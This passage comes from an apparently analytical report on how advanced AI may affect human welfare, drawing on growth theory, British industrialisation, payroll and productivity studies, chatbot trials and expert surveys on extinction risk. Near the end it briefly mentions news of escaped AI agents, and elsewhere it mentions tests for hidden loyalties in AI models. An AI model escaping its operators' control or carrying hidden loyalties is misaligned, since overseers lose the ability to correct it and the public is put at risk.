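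*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two of these scenarios, Kulveit's and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts all assume AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might well interrupt AI's advance through elections, lawsuits or unrest. Such scenarios are most plausible if living standards rise throughout, since comfortable people have less reason to revolt.

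AI could also strengthen people's influence, for instance by giving every citizen an adviser as good as any company's lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues want society to look for ways to do this and to limit how fast AI's influence grows. Nobody has observed the whole chain, but researchers can measure parts of it, such as how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. An institute could publish these figures every year, and a steady change in several of them would be better evidence than the present argument.

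### Survival and a good future as separate goals

William MacAskill, a philosopher, separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the quality of the future that follows. He calls the first Surviving and the second Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, multiply them:

expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Flourishing is the value of the future, if people survive, as a percentage of the best they could feasibly achieve. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives an example close to MacAskill's own views, in which the chance of survival is 80 per cent and Flourishing is only 10 per cent. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. The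 second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

MacAskill concludes that the two goals deserve similar priority, not that Flourishing deserves 36 times the money. His main doubt is whether anyone knows how to improve the distant future. If a million dollars could remove 1/1,000 of the risk, the same money would need to solve only 1/36,000 of the Flourishing problem to do equal good, but nobody has shown that it could. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's review, finds the central argument surprisingly robust and the speculation about the future excessive.

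The figure of 10 per cent also depends on an unusual scale. MacAskill thinks a world free of today's worst problems, with plenty of everything people now want, might still be far below the best possible. Jones's curve with a ceiling puts the average American at about 86 per cent of the welfare that any amount of income could provide. With 86 per cent for Flourishing and the same 80 per cent chance of survival, removing the risk would add 17 points and perfecting the future only 11. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Jones's curve covers income alone, while MacAskill also cares about what kinds of lives and societies are possible. But a donor has to decide how good a life can get before comparing the two problems.

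The difference between the goals matters for judging an institute. In the following example, the quality of life if humanity survives is either 30 or 80 on a scale of 100, and extinction scores zero. Each cell gives the expected value:

| | 10% chance of extinction | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Survivors are poor or powerless (30)** | 27 | 29.7 |
| **Survivors live well and govern themselves (80)** | 72 | 79.2 |

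An institute that only lowers extinction risk moves the world from the left column to the right. This saves a great many lives and gives later generations the chance to improve a bad society, but it does not move the world from the upper row to the lower one, because it would not raise wages, share out the income from AI or stop a government from ignoring its citizens. The institute's work is worth more when others succeed at those tasks, since the same reduction in risk adds 7.2 points in the lower row and 2.7 in the upper. If the future held so much suffering that it scored below zero, making survival more likely would lower the expected value.

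An institute that also works against permanent disempowerment already covers part of the second goal. Some of MacAskill's proposals also overlap with safety research, such as preventing small groups from using AI to take power and giving advanced systems good values as well as a willingness to accept correction. Tests for hidden loyalties in an AI model could help prevent a coup whether or not it would have led to extinction. An assessor who counted only lives saved from extinction would miss that benefit.

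## Historical, labour-market and survey evidence on AI and welfare

Theories of growth and disempowerment do not settle whether the gains from AI would reach ordinary people. The history of earlier machines gives some idea of how long that can take and what it depends on. Researchers have also begun to measure AI's effects on jobs, output and well-being, but only over a few weeks or years. For the long run, the only other evidence is the opinions of people who study AI or make forecasts.

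### How long British workers waited

Steam power was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes many industries at once. Britain was the first country to industrialise with it, and economic historians still argue about how its workers fared. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, compared the growth of output with the growth of wages after inflation:

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
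|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Wages did not begin to catch up with output per worker until about 1840, when someone who had started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75. By 1900, real wages were 2.5 times their 1780 level and output per worker was nearly 2.8 times its 1780 level, so wages had made up most of the difference.

In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein estimated that the living standards of an average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark found larger gains in his study of building workers. Nicholas Crafts has argued that labour's share of national income changed little, and that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity also grew slowly. On his account, early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines shifting income away from workers as a class.

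Some groups certainly lost. The earnings of cotton handloom weavers, who numbered more than 200,000 at their peak, fell by more than half in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and the power loom then destroyed their trade.

Health also got worse in some places before it got better. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 40. The cities did not clearly pass their 1820s level until the 1870s. Men born towards the middle of the century appear from army records to have been shorter than those born in the 1820s, which usually means worse food or more disease in childhood. Other historians suspect that recruits were shorter because taller, healthier men had found better jobs than the army.

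Allen attributes the delay in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new machines were so profitable that owners took most of the early gains. They invested their profits, and by about 1840 there was enough capital for demand for labour to grow as fast as technology improved. Political changes may also have helped. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns in 1867 and gave trade unions legal protection in 1871.

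Gains in life expectancy depended heavily on public spending. Jonathan Chapman (2019) estimated that investment in urban infrastructure, such as water supplies and sewers, accounted for 30 to 60 per cent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. Industry had made the country rich enough to afford sewers, but councils still had to borrow the money and build them.

### Why AI might not follow the same pattern

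In Allen's account, wages rose because new factories and railways needed people to run them. If AI and robots could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, owners could keep investing without hiring anyone. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which remained useful through the early industrial period before engines replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, but people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares.

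Speed is another difference. Output per worker took 60 years to rise by 46 per cent after 1780, but at 10 per cent a year the same rise would take four years. Companies might get through the early, unequal stage much faster, but governments would not necessarily pass reforms or build public services fifteen times as quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity suggests slower change. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. To get the full benefit, owners had to replace a central steam engine with many small motors and redesign the factory around them.

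### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied AI and jobs using American employment records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with or do. They then compared employment in each exposure group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

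They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

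The change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly adjusted. The change was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and made companies more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or leave out technology firms.

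Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own checks raise more serious doubts. The gap between exposed and other occupations shrinks when they compare occupations that need similar levels of education, so a weak market for graduates could explain part of it. AI could also act through education, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

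Other research is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only a month before the end of that year, which slightly weakens the case that AI caused them. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots by 2024 and could rule out average changes of more than about 1 per cent. But their survey covered people who already had jobs, so it would reveal less about people companies never hired.

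AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though by less than 19 per cent. The effect on their lives depends on what they did instead. Some may have found work in less exposed occupations, which grew. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms ended about 2 per cent below its starting level, while employment rose in every older age group.

### Effects on output

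If AI makes people more productive, society has more to share. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best became slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

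AI helps beginners most, yet companies hire fewer of them, which can happen if the amount of work is fixed. When each agent handles 15 per cent more calls, a company with the same number of calls needs only 87 agents for every 100 it had, and the easiest way to reduce the number is not to replace people who leave. If cheaper service attracted enough new customers, the company would need more agents instead.

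People are also poor judges of how much they gain from AI. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR has since said that AI probably now speeds such developers up. A repeat of the trial was hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

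These studies measure single tasks or jobs. A company that writes reports 15 per cent faster may only produce more reports. The studies also don't show who would receive any extra income.

### Chatbots and well-being

Chatbots can directly affect people's mood, friendships and learning. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Half used it for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than in the waiting group. However, the waiting group received no treatment, and staff supervised the chatbot's conversations.

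The evidence on ordinary chatbots is less encouraging. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who spent the most time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the experiment could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

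There is stronger evidence that unrestricted use of AI can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice problems. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did much better while they had it, but then scored 17 per cent lower than the comparison group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

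In each experiment the result depended on the chatbot's design or how people used it, so an average effect of "AI on well-being" may not mean much. The experiments were also short, and four weeks of daily conversation cannot show what happens to someone who grows up with an AI companion.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known evidence on AI's long-run effects comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also led the 2017 survey at FHI. AI Impacts writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and what will follow. The newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024.

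| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which such machines are as likely as not | Median chance of extinction or similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The last column covers human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to this report's definition of existential risk. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the average answer in 2024 was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

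Most respondents were still optimistic. Another AI Impacts question asked them to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from 2016: 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for extremely bad, such as extinction. Medians need not add up to 100. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

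A more recent survey is smaller and weaker. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-run effect. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5 per cent expected it to be fairly or very good, 19.4 per cent somewhat negative and 9.7 per cent extremely negative.

### How wording and selection change the answers

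AI Impacts has put the danger to humanity to researchers in four ways, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares. The results from 2023 were:

| Question | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

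The last event is one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet different people answered the two questions, and those asked about losing control gave higher numbers, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine.

Many people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10 per cent. The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 therefore overstates the change in people's answers. The average for the same question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

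Wording has an even larger effect on dates. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be fully automatable, the answer was 2098. When the question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. Anyone who accepts both dates must explain why machines that outperform people at everything could not take over some occupations for another 56 years.

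The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, from which it removed people it had invited by mistake. If only 20 per cent of the researchers who did not reply would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 per cent, compared with 51 per cent among those who replied. AI Impacts found that most groups it could compare in 2023 responded at similar rates, but it could not compare people by how worried they were.

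A public event on AI risk at Harvard University is a more extreme example of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 per cent before the event began, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

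Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' complaint that asking about extinction in a survey promotes the idea the survey is supposed to test. A survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern gives this some support, because only 3 per cent named existential risk. But a person can think a disaster 10 per cent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

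### Forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, questions the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026, when it asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years:

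| Share who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People to get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Most experts therefore expect AI to do good overall but to damage something that matters a great deal to people's happiness. Each person decides how to weigh the two when judging whether the overall effect is "positive".

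The public's optimism about AI depends on who asks and how. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, almost the same share as in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but only 17 per cent of the public did.

Americans are even more pessimistic about AI's present effects. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent a positive one. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Fifty-five per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The poll followed weeks of news about escaped AI agents and researchers resigning in protest. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same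 month, found Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs.

### How much expert opinion is worth

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That was 84 per cent of the predicted increase, with more than seven months of the year left.

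The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress on larger questions. Its median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects this in 2050 if it happens at all. To qualify, an AI must outperform very good professionals in all non-physical work. AI Impacts' definition requires more than this, yet the panel's date is eight years later, so at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong about the timing.

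These mistakes do not show that experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about welfare. If AI arrives sooner than they expect, cures for diseases may come sooner, but safety researchers and governments will also have less time to prepare. An expert's record of predicting benchmark results is also poor evidence of how well they can judge what a society will do with AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated existential risks for months. After the debate, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The institute later checked their short-term predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but participants who had predicted the near future better did not hold noticeably different views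 about extinction, so short-term accuracy gave little help in choosing between the two figures. If an institute removes a fixed share of the risk, a donor who uses the experts' figure will estimate its benefit as about eight times larger than one who uses the superforecasters' figure.

AI researchers know more than most people about how AI systems work and fail, but they have no special knowledge of wages, elections or loneliness, which also affect long-run human welfare. Nobody has seen enough comparable transitions to learn how often they go wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds anchoring to the known problems with surveys of AI researchers, meaning that people stay close to a number they have already seen. Most AI researchers have by now heard that their colleagues put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent.

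The surveys are good evidence that serious concern extends well beyond a few institutes, which weakens the argument that experts see nothing to worry about. But they give little reason to think the true chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent rather than 1 or 30.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Historical evidence and early evidence on AI both suggest that a new technology can raise output while leaving a particular group worse off. In Britain that group included skilled weavers in mid-career. American payroll data suggest that it is now people looking for a first job. About 70 per cent of AI researchers are seriously concerned that AI will increase inequality.

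The evidence conflicts most on timing. Steam and electricity took decades to change most people's lives, and the small effects in Denmark are consistent with another slow change. But AI researchers' central estimate for when machines will be able to do everything better than people is now 16 years away, about a quarter of the time British wages lagged behind output in Allen's figures. If they are right, political reforms like those that followed industrialisation would have to come much faster.

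British workers eventually became far richer and healthier, which also supports more optimism about the final result than many researchers feel. Half of the researchers in the 2024 survey see at least a 10 per cent chance of a loss from which humanity never recovers. The British record provides little evidence about that risk, because steam engines could not have permanently taken control away from people.

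The next few years of payroll data could show whether AI is following the pattern of industrialisation. The comparison will look sound if young people who cannot get jobs exposed to AI find other work at rising wages. It will look much weaker if the gap spreads to experienced workers, and then to the occupations people had turned to instead.
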